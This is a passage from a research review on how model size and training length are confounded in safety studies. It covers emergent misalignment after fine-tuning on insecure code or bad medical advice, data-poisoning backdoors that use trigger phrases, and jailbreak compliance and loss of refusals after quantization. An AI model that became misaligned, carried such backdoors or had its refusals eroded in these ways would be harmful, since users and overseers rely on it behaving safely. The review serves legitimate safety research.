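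### Practical tests across widths

Reproducible features are useful only if they help with a task. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Their main comparison used widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, so this is a matched-token comparison.

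Wider SAEs recovered more of the model's loss, and another language model could describe their features more accurately. They did worse on other tests, including one for absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not activate on a few such words because other features already cover them. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once.

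Karvonen and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 16,000-feature TopK and ReLU SAEs to check the training length. Many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. If the 65,000-feature SAEs follow Gao and colleagues' exponents, they would reach the same stage after about 120 million tokens, and they were trained on 500 million. Severe undertraining is therefore unlikely to have caused the trends. The estimate is rough because the exponents describe reconstruction error on other models. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from more training.

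The increase in absorption probably reflects width. Matryoshka SAEs had the same token budget and largely avoided it, so the budget alone is a poor explanation unless Matryoshka SAEs also converge much faster. Width could plausibly increase absorption because a wide dictionary has room for many specific features, and the SAE is sparser when it uses one specific feature in place of a general and a specific one. It is less clear whether more training would reduce absorption. In two configurations tested by *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ten times as much data made the absorption score worse in one and better in the other.

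Those configurations also show practical measures converging at different times. Doubling the training data from the middle budget to the largest left loss recovered at about 0.96 in both. But the score for how well a language model could describe the features rose from 0.717 to 0.736 in one and from 0.721 to 0.751 in the other. A researcher who used loss recovered to decide when to stop training would have missed that improvement.

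The evidence for a second decline in SAEBench is much weaker. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it should judge profession. In most SAE designs, scores fell as width increased, and Karvonen and colleagues still saw the decline when they varied how many features they deleted. But Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He checked how much scores varied between repeated measurements, whether they agreed with known answers on synthetic SAEs, and whether they could distinguish stages of training. Spurious correlation removal and a related test, targeted probe perturbation, both failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them. Training the SAEs for longer would not fix this problem, because it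 lies in the test itself.

The evidence on whether wider SAEs are better for detection is mixed. For each of 61 labelled datasets, Gao and colleagues looked for the single SAE feature that best predicted the label. Wider SAEs generally did better, and on GPT-4 the score improved throughout training even though the SAEs never saw the labels. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test and found only small differences between widths, but the test is noisy, so this doesn't mean that the SAEs have converged. Single features beat single values from the model's activations, but a probe trained directly on the activations can combine all of those values.

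Gao and colleagues needed wider SAEs to reach the same error on larger language models when k was fixed. If a researcher trains SAEs of the same width on a small and a large model and finds a deception feature only in the small one, the large model may still represent deception. Its SAE may have been too narrow or not fully trained.

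## Fine-tuned models compared after the same number of steps

The SAEs and probes in the last two sections were mostly at risk of too little training, but a fine-tuned model can also be trained for too long. Researchers who fine-tune models of several sizes often train each one on the same examples for the same number of steps. When training stops, one model may still be learning the task while another learned it long before. If bad behaviour develops mainly after a model has learned the task, only the second model will show it, and the difference will look like an effect of size.

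Suppose a large model needs 12 steps to learn 95% of a task and a small one needs 60, and each starts to misbehave after 1.5 times that many steps. The large model starts to misbehave at step 18 and the small one at step 90. A researcher who stops training both at step 40 will find misbehaviour only in the large model, although the small one would also misbehave if its training continued to step 90.

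### Equal settings and unequal progress

The number of steps in a fine-tuning run follows from three settings:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size.

If two datasets differ in size, training for the same number of epochs with the same batch size takes a different number of steps on each. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a difference in safety between the resulting models could come from the content of the datasets or from the number of steps. To compare two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, they cut Alpaca from about 52,000 examples to 14,624, the size of Dolly. With batches of 64, each epoch then took 229 steps on either dataset, whereas an epoch on the full Alpaca dataset would have taken more than 800.

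Even after this correction, Dolly contained more tokens than Alpaca. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca.

Equal steps can also change a model by very different amounts. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the datasets' questions, it ended up much less harmful than when they used the datasets' answers, probably because its own answers contained little that was new to it. Results also vary with the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, versions of this model that differed only in seed complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests. A gap of a few points between two model sizes, with one run each, could easily be noise.

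The learning rate affects progress as much as the number of steps does. Most of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. The AI company Thinking Machines publishes a rule for choosing a LoRA learning rate. In Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams*, the recommended rate is

rate = 0.0005 × (2000 / width)^P,

where P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. Doubling the width lowers the rate by 42% for Llama but only 5% for Qwen. If a comparison pools the two families and follows this rule, learning rate varies with family as well as size.

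*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found no need to lower the learning rate for larger models. The study fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on four commercial datasets. The best LoRA rate was about 0.001 at every size, and using it everywhere raised the loss on held-out examples by less than 0.01. At three times that rate, the larger models were the first to become unstable. Llama 3.1 8B often ended up worse than before fine-tuning. A shared learning rate can therefore be fair in the middle of the usable range but harm large models near the top.

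O'Neill and colleagues also trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on three times as many fresh examples. The loss fell in every experiment, so none of the models had converged after one epoch on the smaller dataset. The improvement depended mostly on the dataset rather than the model's size, which suggests that the three models had made similar progress towards convergence. The models in the main case below differ in size by a factor of more than 160, so their progress could be much less equal.

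Matching models on their task scores would not guarantee equal training either, because a score can stay level while the model keeps changing. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a standard test was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. Over the same period, its perplexity on the reference solutions more than quadrupled, and its average accuracy on six less familiar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%.

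### Emergent misalignment in 13 models

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. If larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment, fine-tuning them carries a risk that tests on small models would miss.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model with LoRA on 5,400 code examples for one epoch, or 43 steps. They set each model's learning rate using what they call established scaling heuristics, but don't say which ones. Fine-tuning on harmless code can also weaken a model's alignment, so they trained a second version of each model on secure code.

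Both versions then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The researchers defined severity as the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, and counted a run as misaligned if this difference was statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed.

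They also tested saved checkpoints to find the last one where the gap was not significant. The table shows this last safe step and how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Parameters | Severity in each run | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06, 4.42 | 8, 8 | 93%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34, 2.29 | 36 in the second run | 99% |
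| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02, 1.21 | 24, 12 | 97%, 75% |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | 2.38 | no checkpoints available | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11, 0.35 | safe throughout | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99, 2.06 | 28 in the second run | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33, −0.37 | safe throughout | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34, 1.00 | 32 in the second run | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29, 0.24 | safe throughout | – |
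| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46, −0.48 | safe throughout | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07, missing | safe in the one run scored | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22, 0.18 | safe throughout | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28, 0.28 | safe throughout | – |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. Across the 13 models, severity correlated with model size at 0.67. In the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by their last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

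They then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and the correlation between severity and size rose to 0.90.

### Had the smaller models simply not reached the point of misalignment?

If overtraining causes misalignment, it might also explain the effect of model size. Large models may learn the task sooner and spend more of the 43 steps overtraining, while training for small models may end before their misalignment begins.

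Most of the last safe steps fit this explanation. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, they fall from 32 at 30 billion parameters to 28 at 70 billion, an average of 18 at 235 billion, and 8 at 671 billion. A straight line through these four points drops by about 18 steps for every tenfold increase in size. Extended to smaller models, the line puts the last safe step at about 44 for an 8B model and 49 for a 4B model, so a 43-step run would end shortly before they became misaligned.

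But the same line predicts misalignment in four models that stayed safe to the end of training. It puts the last safe step at about 37 for GPT-OSS-20B, 33 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, 27 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 22 for GPT-OSS-120B. The line also predicts misalignment too early, because it uses only runs that became misaligned before training ended.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also counts against the explanation. It has as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 but remained safe until step 36 in one run and throughout the other. The base model lacks DeepSeek-V3.1's post-training, so a difference in earlier training between models of the same size changed the last safe step by more than the range among the other affected models.

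Noisy scores may explain part of that delay. A gap of 1.34 was not significant for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, while a smaller gap of 1.02 was clearly significant for Qwen3-235B. Based on the published p-values, a gap of up to about 1.7 would have counted as safe in the base model's second run, compared with at most 0.7 for Qwen3-235B. The base model may therefore have begun to change well before step 36.

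The last safe step has a more general weakness, because it depends on severity as well as timing. Two models' alignment gaps might both grow steadily from the first step, one reaching 4 points by step 40 and the other reaching 1. If the smallest detectable gap were 0.8 points, the first model would stop counting as safe at step 8 and the second at step 32, even though both began to change at the same time. This can't fully explain DeepSeek-V3.1's early misalignment, since in its first run the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. But it could explain some of the apparent trend among the other models.

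A model can score as safe even though fine-tuning has changed it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Some of the misalignment had apparently formed before the last safe step.

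### No comparison at equal task progress

A direct test would compare models of different sizes when they have learned the task equally well. The paper's appendices contain no such comparison. They define task progress as

progress = (initial security score − current score) / (initial security score − final score),

where the security score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. Each model's progress is relative to its own final score, so every model ends at 100% by definition. If one model's score fell from 90 to 10 and another's from 90 to 60, both would have made 100% progress, even though the second had learned much less of the task.

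The measure can still show when a model stopped improving. In its first run, Llama-3.1-8B had reached its final level by step 31, and it remained aligned for the rest of training. In its second run, it reached that level by step 20, but the alignment scores for that run are missing. Several other small models also stopped improving on the task before training ended. A small model can therefore reach its plateau on the task without becoming broadly misaligned in the remaining steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after reaching 93% to 100%, so a fixed delay between learning the task and becoming misaligned does not explain the difference well. The delay could still be much longer in small models.

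The models learned at very different speeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, while Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it by step 12 in one run. The 8B Llama model had reached its plateau by step 20 in one run, so speed did not simply increase with size.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, and several small models became less truthful after training on insecure code. The last safe step was 20 or 31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for the much larger Qwen3-235B, so small models did not consistently change later. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it was step 40, so both would have counted as unaffected if training had ended there instead of at step 43.

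The medical results are the best evidence that late onset can't explain the whole effect of size. Eleven of the 12 models had their last safe step at step 4 or earlier, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. Every model was therefore unsafe for most of its training, yet severity still rose strongly with size. Differences in training progress could still contribute, because the smaller models might have become worse with more training. Between 4% and 72% of the eventual improvement in training loss had occurred by the last safe step, depending on the model, and the paper doesn't compare severity at equal loss.

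### How strong is the effect of size?

Schreiber and Goldstein treat size as the main predictor of emergent misalignment, but they warn that 13 models are few, that the two most severely affected models may drive the correlation, and that size is confounded with model family. Their published severities support this caution. With size on a logarithmic scale, which differs slightly from their calculation, the correlation between size and severity is about 0.75 for all 13 models but only 0.34 for the nine with 120 billion parameters or fewer. With so few models, the smaller correlation could easily be chance.

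The study's suggested threshold of about 200 billion parameters also depends on how parameters are counted. The study used total parameters, which makes Qwen3-235B more than three times the size of Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, three mixture-of-experts models reached about the loss expected of a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the active and total parameters. For Qwen3-235B, that mean is about 72 billion, close to the size of Llama-3.1-70B, which was affected in only one run.

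Other studies of smaller models disagree about how size affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Dickson and colleagues (2025), who tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned, but the correlation, with a magnitude of 0.63, was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein consider this result consistent with a threshold at a much larger size. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who used medical data and found misalignment in about 42% of answers from Qwen3-32B but at most 9% from the 8B version. Both models belong to the same family, but they may not have progressed equally in fine-tuning.

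Training settings can greatly change severity even when model size stays the same. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, severity fell from 2.38 to 0.56 while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. That would move GPT-4o from second place among the 13 models to below Qwen3-30B-Base. Differences in learning rate between models could therefore produce a substantial part of a study's trend in severity with model size.

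### Misalignment and training loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32B Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. In most cases, misalignment increased as training loss fell.

They then tried to break this link by training one of the Qwen models on the financial data with different learning-rate schedules. If the schedule affected alignment independently of training loss, some runs should have combined low loss with good alignment, so the researchers looked for pairs in which the run with lower loss was also better aligned. On more than 200 test questions, alignment in these pairs differed by at most about 2 to 5 points out of 100. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84.

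The study didn't test the effect of model size, but its result suggests how size could affect misalignment. O'Neill and colleagues found that larger models reached lower loss after one epoch on the same examples. If misalignment increases as loss falls, the larger models would also be more misaligned. Loss would then mediate the effect of size, as in pre-training. If the larger models instead had lower loss because their learning rate was better chosen, loss would be a confound.

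The result also may not hold across sizes, because the relationship between training loss and misalignment may differ between models. For Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so it gave little information about later changes in alignment. A 4B and a 671B model with the same training loss might also differ greatly in misalignment, and only an experiment with several sizes could show whether they do.

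### Data poisoning after equal training

The apparent effect of model size on data poisoning, the insertion of harmful examples into a model's training data, also depends on what researchers hold equal. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that a 3B model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as a 770M model. Larger models also reached the same error rate in fewer training steps, so part of the gap at a given step reflected how quickly each model learned. The researchers suggested stopping training early as a defence.

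Bowen, Murphy and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset weakened the model's refusals, another introduced political bias, and the third added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. They trained every model for five epochs, or about 6,250 steps, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 4.

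The next table shows how strongly learned harmful behaviour increased with the logarithm of model size after each epoch, controlling for model series and poisoning rate.

| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

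By the fifth epoch, the effect of model size was statistically significant for the first two datasets but not for the third, the backdoor dataset. The effect grew or levelled off on the first two datasets and shrank only slightly on the third after the second epoch. If small models had just been slower to learn, it should have shrunk as they started to catch up.

This is evidence against a short delay in the small models, but it doesn't show that they had converged. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five epochs, and the first two accounted for 64% of its total, so every model had less opportunity to change in later epochs. A longer run with its own learning-rate schedule would be a better test than extra epochs at a rate close to zero.

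The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets, with larger versions less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may be responsible, or that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. They suggest that the overall trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. The first explanation would apply to harmless behaviour too, so they propose testing whether size has a stronger effect on harmful behaviour than on harmless behaviour.

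Faster learning is still a real risk when an attacker is limited to a fixed dataset and number of epochs, so the trend across model sizes without matching for convergence is the relevant one in that case. That trend doesn't establish that small models would remain less affected after longer training.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, they added the same number of poisoned documents, which taught the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

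The poisoning study compared the models at equal fractions of their training. At each point, the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but different amounts of clean text. The attack succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and only 0.00016% for the 13B model. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training across sizes, especially with 500 documents.

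The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. To check whether clean text diluted the attack, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the results were similar. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack's success.

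Bowen and colleagues gave models of every size the same clean and poisoned data, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, so their results do not necessarily conflict. If extra clean data weakens an attack even slightly, the equal results that Souly and colleagues found across sizes mean that larger models are somewhat more susceptible, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues favour this reading. If clean data has no effect, their results imply that size has little effect on this attack.

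The outcome they measured may also hide differences in susceptibility. By the end of training, the trigger raised output perplexity by more than 200, far above the increase of 50 they counted as success, so models that differed in susceptibility could all have passed. Learning to produce gibberish may be simpler than learning the harmful behaviours that Bowen and colleagues tested. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

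## Why larger models seemed to withstand compression and damage better

After fine-tuning a model, developers often compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The weights of a 70B model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. When a small and a large model have trained on the same amount of text, the large one usually loses less performance when quantized, which makes size seem protective.

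To quantize a group of weights, a program chooses a scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to a whole number. The model later multiplies that number by the scale. With a scale of 0.01, the program stores a weight of 0.0374 as 4, and the model uses 0.04. Four bits allow only 16 whole numbers, so the rounding is coarse.

This matters for safety because people often use a compressed copy of the model that evaluators tested. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed, often by a third party. Models hosted online can also differ from the original. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checked 31 versions of Meta's models hosted by nine companies and found that the output of several was detectably different from that of the weights Meta had published.

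### A formula for the added loss

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured how the damage depends on both size and training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens. They quantized each checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits and fitted the added loss as

ΔL = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967),

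where ΔL is the loss of the quantized model minus that of the 16-bit original, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters without embeddings, and P is the number of bits per weight.

For a 10B model trained on 200 billion tokens and quantized to 4 bits, the three powers come to about 859,000, 182 and 2,039, so the added loss is 0.017 × 859,000 / (182 × 2,039), or 0.039. The probability that the model typically gives the correct next token therefore falls by about 4%. For a 1B model with the same training, the added loss is 0.066. Quantizing to 3 bits instead would multiply both added losses by nearly 5, and quantizing to 2 bits would multiply them by 45.

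Size seems to help so far, but the 10B model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the 1B model on 200. The next table applies the formula to three kinds of comparison. Its last row also uses the loss law that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to the 16-bit Pythia models.

| What is equal | Tokens, 1B | Tokens, 10B | Added loss at 4 bits, 1B | Added loss at 4 bits, 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200B | 200B | 0.066 | 0.039 |
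| Tokens per parameter (20) | 20B | 200B | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Loss before quantization | 200B | about 19B | 0.066 | 0.011 |

The larger model loses 41% less in the matched-token comparison but twice as much in the matched-ratio one. Rewriting the formula shows why:

ΔL = 0.017 · (D/N)^0.5251 · N^0.2990 / P^5.4967.

In a suite that trains every size on the same text, a model ten times larger has a tenth of the tokens per parameter. According to the formula, that alone cuts the damage by 70%. The larger size doubles the remaining damage, bringing it to about 60% of the smaller model's. If tokens per parameter fairly measures training progress, the large Pythia models looked robust only because they were undertrained relative to the small ones.

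The benefit at equal tokens still applies when a developer has a fixed amount of text and is deciding how large a model to train, but not when the developer gives larger models more text.

### How far the formula holds

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that undertrained models tolerate rounding because their weights are still changing. The sampled weights changed a lot between early checkpoints, but often only beyond the third or fourth decimal place between late ones. Rounding may therefore push a settled model's weights outside the range they have recently occupied. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by intervening on the weight changes.

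The trends were almost identical with two other quantization methods. The researchers also fitted the same form of equation to the Spectra suite and to released Llama and Qwen models, and their graphs show good agreement. But they fitted new constants for these models, so the agreement supports the equation's form more than its original constants. Spectra provides no test of the effect of training length, because every model in it trained on 300 billion tokens.

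Predictions far beyond the data are rough. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 70B model at 4 bits would reach an added loss of 0.2 after training on about 17 trillion tokens, whereas the formula above gives about 10 trillion.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from its own models, which had 30 million to 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. In its formula, the loss added by quantization rises with tokens to the power 0.51 and falls with model size to the power 0.34. A tenfold increase in size would then cut the added loss by 55% at equal tokens but raise it by 46% at equal tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues consider the exponents similar enough to treat the damage as roughly a function of tokens per parameter, in which case size would have little or no effect at equal ratios. In their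 most heavily trained small models, further training even made the quantized version worse.

### Training length or learning rate?

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that these studies attributed an effect of the learning rate to training length. They quantized checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open 3B model that trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage from quantization stayed fairly level for most of that time, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay.

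They also trained a 160M model at a constant learning rate and added a cooldown at several points between about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The damage after the cooldown was about the same each time. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with cosine schedules, the damage again grew with the number of training tokens. With a constant learning rate and a cooldown, it grew more slowly in a 70M model and didn't grow in a 160M model.

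The criticism is strongest against the Pythia results, because those checkpoints came from partway through long runs and the learning rate changed along with the token count. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the same problem in the first scaling laws. The criticism is weaker against the results of Kumar and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each token count and saw the same trend with a linear schedule, although they checked this only at 30 million parameters.

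The dispute affects estimates of the effect of size because the matched-ratio result depends on the token exponent. If training length had no effect of its own, undertraining could not explain why large models lose less, and their whole advantage at equal tokens would come from size or some other difference in training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues made this comparison under controlled conditions at only two small sizes, so they can't determine how much of the advantage would remain in larger models.

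Their results also count against a proposal by Ouyang and colleagues to use the added loss to measure how fully trained a model is. Two models with the same size and token count can differ in added loss because of their learning rates.

### Heavily trained models and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also changes a finished model's weights, and long pre-training can make that change more harmful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction training to different checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens had been better than the 2.3-trillion-token one before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks.

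The 1B model's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. A 7B OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. The 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to match the 1B model's ratio, so the absence of a decline may not mean that larger models are sturdier.

Springer and colleagues point out that the learning rate also differed between these public checkpoints. They therefore trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding random noise of a fixed strength to the weights did more damage to models with more pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model sometimes removed the decline, but in other cases models still lost general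 ability.

This is good evidence that longer training can make small models more fragile, at least under the cosine schedule used in every run. The evidence concerns lost ability, so it doesn't show that heavily trained models are more prone to the misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

### Models trained on faulty hardware

Random hardware errors are a harsher test than rounding. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, simulated chips that save energy but sometimes drop small blocks of a calculation. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, at different fault rates. They trained the ten smaller sizes on 10, 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, so they could vary size and amount of training separately. They trained the six larger sizes only on 20 or fewer tokens per parameter.

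A model's useful capacity was measured as the size of a fault-free model that would perform equally well, divided by the model's own size. If a 100M model with faults matches a 40M model without them, its useful capacity is 40%. Among models trained with faults, this share first fell as size increased and then recovered. The share was estimated for unlimited training data, by removing the data term from a fitted loss law, to try to correct for unequal convergence.

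That correction is least reliable for the largest models, and the recovery depends on those models. No model with more than about 110 million parameters was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted law also assumes that extra text helps models of every size equally, but Videau and colleagues found that larger models gain more from it. McCourt and colleagues checked that the recovery was visible without their formula for size, but the check still required removing the fitted data term.

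A separate experiment tested the effect of training duration. The researchers took 50M-parameter models that had been trained without faults, on eight token counts spanning a hundredfold range, and then introduced faults. Extra training helped less as faults became more common, and at high fault rates it made the models worse. The study's evidence that size helps comes from models trained with faults. Because this experiment used only one size, it can't show whether large models trained without faults withstand them better than small ones.

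### Refusal after compression

Most of these studies measured loss or general ability, but safety behaviour can change in other ways. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much the rate of refusing harmful requests changed for three of these models under two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

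| Model | Change in refusal, AWQ | Change in refusal, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −62 points | −68 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −23 points | −21 points |
| Mistral 7B | −16 points | −12 points |

In all six cases, a standard score for answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. Larger models appear to keep more of their refusals, but the comparison doesn't control for training. The 1B Llama had more training tokens per parameter than the 3B, and Mistral comes from another developer. Phi-2, which is close in size to the 3B Llama, lost 55 points under GPTQ, so size alone predicts the damage poorly.

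Kaya found that even the direction of the change after quantization can vary among models of similar size. With one kind of 4-bit quantization, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, while Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant change on those prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer to harmful requests, the quantized Qwen model continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before quantization.

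Loss predicted these changes poorly. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to the Llama model, the likelihood it assigned to harmless text barely changed, yet it already complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often. Random errors of the same size as the real one had an average effect close to zero, so the pattern of the rounding mattered more than its size, and the formulas for added loss can't predict such changes.

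Greater size doesn't always help with other safety-related properties either. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested Llama models from 1B to 70B and found that accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits in the model. But the models whose uncertainty best separated right answers from wrong ones were moderately sized and quantized to 4 bits. The Llama models also differed in their training, so size alone may not explain this result.

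None of these experiments varied size and training length separately and then measured refusal after compression. The advantage of larger models at equal tokens was measured in loss, so it doesn't show that a compressed large model will still refuse what the original refused. Kaya recommends testing each compressed version against its original, along with an 8-bit copy to show how much the results vary when compression barely affects loss.

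## Designs that separate size from training

Commercial developers have little reason to vary size and training separately, because it means paying for models that nobody will use. Several research groups have trained suites of models that come closer to separating the two. Each suite holds one aspect of training equal across sizes, which forces another to vary.

### Equal tokens

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Every model trained on 299.9 billion tokens in 143,000 updates, and the researchers released 154 checkpoints of each. If two sizes differ at the same step, the cause can't be the training data or its order.

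Other aspects of the Pythia models' training differ. The 70M model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on 25. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. All the models use a batch size of about 2 million tokens, which is four to eight times the usual size for models with under a billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues found no convergence problems with this batch size, but Porian and colleagues found that oversized batches hurt small models in short runs. The shared batch size may therefore matter more at Pythia's early checkpoints than at the end of training. The early checkpoints also come before the learning-rate schedule has finished.

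Pythia's smallest models trained past their best point. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from the training set. In models with up to 410 million parameters, loss reached a minimum and then rose late in training. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 160M model scored 79.6% at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. The Chinchilla loss law can't describe the rise in loss, because its data term only shrinks as a model trains on more data.

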